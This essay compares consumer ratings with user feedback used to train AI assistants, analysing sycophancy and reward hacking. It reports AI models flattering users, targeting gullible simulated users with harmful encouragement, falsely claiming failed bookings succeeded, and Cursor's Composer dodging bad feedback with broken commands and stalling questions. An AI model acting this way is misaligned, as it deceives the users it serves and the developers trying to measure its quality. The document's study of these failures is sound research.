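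A small change in the weight given to each signal can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply three points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid reply's combined score is 0.2 points higher (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

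OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | These looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users |
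| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts because the trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn better thumbs ratings, so one would expect it to do well in the trial whether or not its replies had improved.

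OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an "early assessment". It gave no figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The update combined several changes, so readers can't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the others. Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would show how much each contributed. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

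In response, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change should help with advice that users come to regret, but it will do less about mistakes they never discover.

### Ratings of agreeable advice

Sycophancy predates the April update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

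The researchers then tested whether people rate replies that take their side more highly. The final version, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

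In the live chats, people who got the agreeable model rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The 9% corresponds to 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging from the margin of error, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If one person from each group rated the model they had used, the agreeable model would therefore get the higher rating about 59% of the time. That preference is modest for any one user, but training on millions of ratings can pick it up very reliably.

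It is less clear that the preferred replies were worse. In the imagined conflicts, the standard of quality was the forum's verdict, itself a community vote. In the live chats, nobody established who had been right, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. The alternative to the agreeable model was also quite harsh, treating the person's behaviour as morally unacceptable. A balanced adviser that listened and then disagreed might have earned better ratings, as doctors can when they refuse a treatment but take the patient's concerns seriously.

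The participants' comments suggest that they couldn't easily recognise flattery. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeable model as for the other one. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. What they were told made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the conflict.

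### Approval of conversations that may mislead

The participants in those experiments were paid, whereas Sharma and colleagues examined ratings that people had chosen to give Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that Claude might be undermining the user's judgment. The classifier flagged conversations that could give someone false beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting them. It also flagged conversations in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, for instance by asking Claude to script every message to a romantic partner.

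In all three categories, the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect users rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

Ratings were also above average when a user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's judgment or followed its script, often including expressions of regret. Some users said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Users who noticed a harm could give a low rating, but someone who has come to believe a false theory doesn't know that anything went wrong. Similarly, patients can't mark a doctor down for a missed diagnosis they don't know about.

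The comparison can't show that users approved because of the harmful part of a conversation, since each rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rely heavily on Claude may also be more enthusiastic about it in general, just as some patients may be both easily satisfied and keen on treatment. The classifier makes mistakes, and it mostly detects a risk of harm rather than actual harm. Severe cases were also rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones.

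Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit replies that take over someone's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the replies scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection did not substantially raise or lower the share of problematic replies, which suggests that a developer can avoid amplifying users' preference for them.

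### Training on users who are easily won over

Neither study trained a model on the ratings it examined. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. They then trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

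The experiments used four settings. In one, people asked a chatbot therapist about an urge they knew was harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, people asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the people couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use when acting as a therapist, and said that failed bookings had gone through when acting as a booking assistant. The booking case is more realistic, because a real customer would also be pleased to hear that the booking had worked and might rate the conversation before finding out that it hadn't.

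Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward encouragement to relapse, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did so to 2% in the therapy setting. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A small minority of users can lead a model to give them encouragement instead of sound advice, because the model can treat users differently. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and two give it only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets two. A model that can tell the groups apart can get all 100 by giving each group what it rewards. The average rating hides the problem because approval rises from 98% to 100%.

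In the main experiment, a description of each user hinted at whether they were gullible, which made the gullible ones easy to identify. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target gullible users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups. A real assistant with a memory of past conversations could have many such clues.

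Two remedies had mixed results. The researchers added standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about bookings to another form of deception. It learned to talk people out of making a booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather.

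Standard tests would have missed much of this, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were easily won over, the scores didn't differ at all, presumably because the benchmark questions didn't resemble those users' messages.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that would happen in a commercial product. None of the feedback came from real people, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. They also trained mainly on users' approval, which companies usually combine with other signals. The problem also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

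### Competing for votes on a public leaderboard

Developers also have a reason to seek approval from people who aren't their customers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site assigns each model a strength, π, so that

chance that model A beats model B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

It then converts the strengths into scores. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

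In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in LMArena's rankings. This version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta had released to the public, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The Decoder (2025) reports that its replies were longer, used more formatting and often contained emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). After LMArena added the released version, a user found it in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

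The gap suggests that tuning a model for conversation can win a lot of votes. The rankings don't show whether the tuning made the answers worse, because they include no independent measure of quality.

Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

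In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the study. It pointed out that the two copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points, because the result depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions would vary.

This objection is right, and the study's own figures illustrate it. In one passage, testing ten versions raises the score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. On average, the best of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. The first gain therefore requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against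 an equal rival, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes come in.

Collecting new votes removes luck from a model's score, but not voters' preference for long replies and emoticons. LMArena argued that any substantial rise in a score has to come from real improvements to the model, which follows only if voters reliably reward better answers. Among other changes, it planned to label some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes, which also addresses luck but not voters' preferences.

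Singh and colleagues also found private tests mainly by large companies and none by academic laboratories, and said that a few developers had received special treatment. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more models.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on the site's data. They trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of the training data that came from Chatbot Arena:

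| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts from the site, on which the models competed against Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other tasks.

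LMArena replied that a language model, rather than human voters, had judged the ArenaHard results. The test therefore measured predicted human approval. MMLU is also a narrow measure of quality. A model could get better at following instructions or explaining solutions without learning new facts, and its MMLU score would stay the same.

Surge AI, which sells human data labelling, reviewed 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If its reviewers were right, the votes were no better than chance. But Surge AI profits when developers pay for expert labels instead of using free votes, and the two answers being compared are often close in quality. The figure is a reason to check more votes independently, ideally on questions with a known answer.

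### How developers use feedback from deployed products

Feedback has also improved products, most clearly where it records what people did with the output. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab to suggest a programmer's next edit, and it can see which suggestions programmers accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

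ZenML reports that training on those decisions cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Fewer unwanted suggestions help someone trying to concentrate, even if the suggestions themselves were no better.

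This result follows from Cursor's reward scheme, which favours a suggestion only when it is likely enough to be accepted. For example, if an accepted suggestion scores three points, a rejected one loses one and making no suggestion scores zero, a suggestion is worth making only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewarding acceptances alone would have encouraged the model to interrupt users constantly.

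Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe putting new versions into the product, observing users' responses and turning them into rewards. According to daily.dev, Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Programmers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, and messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

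An edit that stays in a program is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has usually had a chance to run it. But Cursor's gains are in the same kind of behaviour it used for training, so an independent test of the code would be stronger evidence. Insecure code that runs without errors may also stay in a program for years.

Composer learned to avoid negative feedback without doing better work. Sometimes it produced a broken command, so it was not penalized for a bad edit. It also put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions.

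*CharacterFlywheel* reports that at Meta, predictions of whether users would give a response a thumbs-up usually agreed with the company's main reward model about which version of an assistant was better, but worked poorly as a direct training reward. They discouraged the assistant from asking useful questions, because users often don't give those a thumbs-up.

One reason was that approval varied greatly by type of conversation. If, for example, 90% of ratings for romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60% for requests to make an image, a reward model can predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another. Comparing replies to the same request avoids this problem, but a user who gives an ordinary thumbs-up has seen only one reply.

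Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction as their signal partly because it correlates with whether people keep using the assistant. That correlation makes it less likely that hearts reflect only momentary pleasure. But people may also keep using an assistant that flatters them, as Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would.

Because users rarely rate replies, some researchers infer their opinions from other behavior. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on actions such as clicking, copying and skipping. But a user who doesn't copy a reply may have disliked it or may simply have had no reason to copy it, as when the reply just gives today's date. The researchers' method estimates how likely each reply was to prompt an action and corrects for this. They report that, on standard benchmarks, the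 correction improved both the reward models and the assistants trained with them.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training models on the user's next message. A complaint that an email sounds too formal gives more information about what to change than a thumbs-down does. The method also has to handle messages unrelated to the previous reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 times 4, and the second message has almost no effect on how the model learns to write emails. Learning from corrections should work well for faults that users notice, such as the wrong tone or a program that crashes, but users have no reason to correct a false answer they believe.

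## Where consumer ratings and assistant feedback are alike and where they differ

A user who believes an assistant's false answer is much like a parent whose car seat has never been in a crash, because neither has learned from experience how good the answer or product is. The table compares the main cases by whether raters can check quality and by other features that could affect how well their approval tracks it.

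| Case | Who rates | Can they check quality? | When quality shows | How the rated party can influence ratings | Independent measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | Buyers | In everyday use, but seldom safety | Days to years, or never | Buying reviews | Laboratory tests | 57% |
| Freelancers | Employers | Mostly | By the end of the job | Complaining about bad scores | None, only private answers | 28% of employers who would definitely not rehire gave four stars or more |
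| Uber drivers | Passengers | They can feel hard braking | During the ride | Being pleasant | Phone sensors | Positive, but no rate |
| Wine on Vivino | Drinkers | Taste now, but not ageing | On opening, or years later | Little | Critics' scores | 63% |
| Stack Overflow answers | Programmers | Whether code runs, but seldom security | Minutes, or after an attack | Answering early and at length | Security review | About 50% |
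| Calculus teachers | Students | Clarity, but not lasting learning | In later courses | Coaching for the exam | Exam results | 62% in the same course, 40% in later ones |
| Norwegian GPs | Patients | Manner, but seldom medical skill | Years later, or never | Agreeing to requests | Patients' survival | No relation |
| Community Notes | Volunteers with opposing views | Often, by looking up sources | Usually at once | Organised voting | Expert review | No rate, but 97.5% of displayed vaccine notes were accurate |
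| AI assistants | A small share of users | Depends on the task | Seconds to never | Training on the ratings | Tests with known answers | No reliable figure |

The agreement figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cases differ in how many ratings each item had and how much the items varied in quality. The wine figure also compares one set of opinions with another. Still, approval tends to track quality better where raters can observe what the independent measure covers. Expertise doesn't make up for being unable to observe it. Programmers know far more about code than patients know about medicine, yet their votes identified secure answers no better than patients' ratings identified doctors whose patients lived longer.

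In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) found a similar contrast when training small language models on simulated users' reactions. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. Users in a shopping simulation knew how good each purchase was, but those in a customer-service simulation saw only the conversation and couldn't tell whether the model had done what they asked.

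One judge was a separate model that read the users' reactions. It interpreted the customer-service reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted there were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. In the shopping simulation, an earlier version of this judge mistook polite thanks for success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs in that simulation, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the model's final performance. The users were artificial and the models were tiny, but the experiment, unlike most data from real assistants, included true outcomes to compare with the users' approval.

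### Choosing an item and training a model

A correlation of 0.2 between ratings and quality is weak. It corresponds to an agreement rate of 56%, close to the 57% that CU Boulder reported for Amazon. Ratings this weakly correlated with quality can still help someone who has many items to choose from.

If both scores follow a bell curve and are in standard units, quality equals r times the rating plus a remainder unrelated to the rating. An item's expected quality is therefore r times its rating:

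| Number of items | Expected rating of the top-rated item | Its expected quality if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

A gain of 0.65 standard deviations moves the choice from the middle of the quality range to about the 74th percentile. That is a worthwhile gain for a few seconds of sorting by stars, but the top-rated item still has a one-in-four chance of being worse than average. Going from 10 items to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

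In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that training against a reward model resembles this kind of selection. They used a large reward model to stand in for true quality and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to each new prompt. The largest gain in true quality they could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

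The pattern remained when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But the better reply was more likely to win at every noise level. That isn't true when most users make the same mistake, so the result doesn't show that more feedback would help with those mistakes.

The arithmetic of selection also depends on the link between ratings and quality staying fixed. Choosing the top-rated kettle doesn't change any of the kettles, but training an assistant changes its replies, and may raise their predicted approval without improving them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured this effect using another large reward model as the standard of quality. As training moved a model further from its starting point, quality by this standard rose at first and then fell, while the score that training maximised kept rising.

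*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training a model towards high-scoring replies makes it more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring ones. For example, suppose 20% of a model's replies are sycophantic. Training will increase that share if 40% of its highest-scoring replies are sycophantic, and reduce it if only 10% are.

### Effort goes where it raises the rating most cheaply

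Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

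In their formal model, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. If this is ten hours a week, and the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on care and the hours spent on speed, then a contractor on a fixed wage is willing to spend five hours on each, and the job is worth 5. With any bonus for finishing quickly, however small, the contractor puts all their time into speed and the job is worth nothing, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

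This result is extreme because, in the example, careless work has no value and any time spent on speed is taken away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus is more useful when work on one task makes the other easier. If learning to explain things clearly also makes an assistant's reasoning more accurate, rewarding clear explanations could improve both.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to language models. They treat a model as having limited effort to divide among different aspects of quality, and prove that it will put too little into those the reward leaves out. A less extreme example than the contractor shows how this works. Suppose an assistant has ten units of effort to split between checking facts (c) and pleasant presentation (p), with diminishing returns to both:

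value to the user = 3√c + √p

rating = √c + 3√p

| Goal | Effort on facts | Effort on presentation | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (even split) | 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Highest rating | 1 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Highest value | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose a researcher compares many assistants that all split their effort evenly but differ in how much they have. The ratings would rank them perfectly, for an agreement rate of 100%. Training one of them to get the highest rating would still reduce its value from 8.9 to 6. A high agreement rate among existing assistants therefore doesn't show that the ratings are safe to train on.

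The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the model before training. An assistant that starts with four useful units, evenly split, has a value of 5.7. If training on ratings makes all ten units useful, the value rises to 6, even though most of the effort goes into presentation. Wang and Huang call this distortion "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but training can still improve the assistant despite it.

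They also propose an index that divides the weight a reward gives to each aspect of quality by that aspect's true importance. They say a ratio above 1 means the aspect gets too much effort. But when total effort is limited, the effort an aspect gets depends on how its ratio compares with the others, so an aspect with a ratio of 1.1 can lose effort to one with a ratio of 5.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows effort shifting in practice. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

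| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts from users were generally positively correlated with helpfulness, but training the assistant to get more hearts lowered its helpfulness score. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

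The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert preferences, so it is also a form of approval. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but the direction fits the theory. Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a limited "optimization budget", which is much like the limited effort in the economic model.

### Which differences help and which hurt

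An employer who gives a freelancer four stars may keep that person from getting their next job, which is probably one reason scores rose on the labour site. A thumbs-down on an assistant's answer goes only to the developer. It doesn't damage anyone's public reputation, and users don't see what ratings other people usually give, so both explanations for inflation apply less to assistants. This should make private feedback more candid than public stars. Users can still be polite, as Kongsilp notes, by thanking an assistant for a failed attempt and moving on.

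An Amazon product can collect hundreds of ratings, but a reply usually has only one reader, so it gets at most one rating. A reward model therefore has to learn from ratings of many different replies, and the features those replies share are often stylistic. With 50,000 rated replies that end in a warm farewell and 50,000 that don't, a developer can measure the difference in approval to within about 0.6 percentage points. But a wrong date in one reply gets at most one rating, from someone who probably believed the date was right. Han and colleagues' reward model was indeed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

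Because each reply is unique, an assistant can also please each user in a different way, whereas everyone who buys a particular kettle gets the same product. Williams and colleagues showed how a model can exploit this by treating gullible users differently. The advantage of private, one-off replies is that users can't copy earlier votes, and an outdated favourite can't stay at the top of a page for years.

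A seller who buys reviews knows it is cheating, pays for each one and risks a ban. A model can learn to mislead raters without intending to, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Training can also test far more variations than a seller could. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and four candidate replies per prompt, which comes to roughly five million candidates if each batch contained 128 prompts. A trick that no employee would think of can turn up by chance and then be reinforced. This is probably the most dangerous difference between training an assistant and collecting consumer ratings, although developers can limit the search by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point.

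Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help. When Cursor's Composer model produced broken commands to avoid bad feedback, the company began counting those commands as failures. It also noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline. This approach works for tricks that annoy programmers or show up in usage data, but it is less likely to catch a reply that misleads a satisfied user.

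Assistants also have the disadvantage of getting few ratings. Most employers on the labour site left feedback, but very few messages from Meta's assistant get a heart. The hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so training on them gives those uses extra weight. Discarding unclear feedback leaves even less to learn from. In Kongsilp's shopping simulation, a more careful judge that accepted only clear verdicts kept four of five models close to the best achievable performance for two weeks. The attempts it accepted stayed accurate but were few, and by day 60 the models did no better than those that judged themselves.

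Developers can also ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt, which is an advantage over separate star ratings. In Meister and Reinholtz's counting experiment, the worse job got more stars, but most workers who tried both jobs chose the better one. A user's strictness and expectations matter less when they compare replies, but the comparison doesn't reveal an error that neither reply makes obvious.

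AI developers' biggest advantage over ratings platforms is that they can add other signals. Amazon can't crash-test every car seat it sells, but an AI company can run code, check mathematical answers and pay experts to review medical advice. In the numerical example, a reward that weights the rating and true value equally leads to an even split of effort and a value of 8.9, compared with 6 for the rating alone. Added signals help only if they measure what users miss. The GPT-4o update used several reward signals, and the model still became sycophantic.

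Automated judges can't fully replace users either. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) examined cases where a model fixed a faulty reply with user feedback but failed without it. For a large model and naturally occurring feedback, an automated judge preferred the fixed reply only 34% of the time, compared with 54% for a small model. Users may know what they wanted better than any judge, even if they can't tell whether a medical claim is true.

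### The case against the comparison

A star rating can decide a purchase for a shopper who sorts by stars, whereas a thumbs-up is used in a training process that the developer can test and adjust. The accuracy of the ratings is therefore weak evidence about the finished assistant. *Imperfect Progress* raises a similar objection about consumer reviews, which shoppers combine with other information. Researchers can also study directly what assistants' users reward, so they have less need to infer it from ratings of products and teachers.

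In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how strongly each reply in three collections of human preferences agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. With ties counted as half, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 55% of the time in Anthropic's data from paid workers, 54% in votes from Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach assistants to flatter them.

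Chatbot Arena is an exception. When users there made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.2 points. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to feedback from a real product, because it is the only one in which users vote on replies to their own prompts on an open site. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points. The results evidently depend heavily on who votes and what they are asked to judge.

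Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of sycophancy that have little to do with users' ratings. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. In a separate experiment on one small model, training with an automated judge that emphasized qualities such as empathy and supportiveness produced about three points more inappropriate agreement than training with a judge that de-emphasized them.

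This is a good reason to prefer direct evidence wherever it exists. The consumer cases are more useful for suggesting what to test, especially whether users can see the quality that matters.

### What the comparison predicts

The grades below combine the consumer evidence with what researchers have found in assistants.

| Prediction | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback will track quality better when users can see whether a reply worked | Well supported | Ratings of teachers and doctors missed later outcomes, and Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the model for failures they couldn't see |
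| Training heavily on approval will change an assistant's manner more than its accuracy | Well supported | Meta's assistant became more cheerful and said goodbye more often |
| More ratings won't remove mistakes that most users share | Well supported | Averaging reduces only errors that differ between raters |
| A little weight on user feedback will improve an assistant, but too much will make it worse | Plausible | Quality rose and then fell in simulations |
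| A thumbs-down will reveal more about quality than a thumbs-up | Plausible | Scores below the maximum were the informative ones on the labour site |
| Ratings collected weeks later will be better at identifying bad advice | Plausible | Some users regret following advice they first approved of |
| Users will become more generous with thumbs-up over the years | Unsupported | Private feedback has neither of the likely causes of inflation |
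| Thumbs ratings will agree with quality about 57% of the time | Unsupported | Agreement depends on the task, the users and the range of replies |
| Training on user feedback will make assistants worse overall | Unsupported | The result depends on the other signals and on what users can check |

The prediction about a little feedback is plausible only because Meta's helpfulness score fell even at the lower weight. If hearts measure something valuable that the helpfulness score leaves out, such as comfort, the assistant may still have improved. A test would need to measure several kinds of quality without using either reward model.

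OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the prediction about negative feedback. But users also dislike some correct refusals and unwelcome truths, so a developer would have to check whether negative votes are equally reliable in those cases.

Later ratings can help only with mistakes that users discover. Sharma and colleagues found cases where people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of these people still held the beliefs and didn't express regret. They might give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later.

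A developer could test the first prediction fairly easily by collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on replies it already knows to be correct or incorrect. Half the replies would be code that users can run, and half would be factual claims that users are unlikely to check. If users favoured the correct replies equally often in both groups, the most important pattern in the consumer cases would not apply to assistants.
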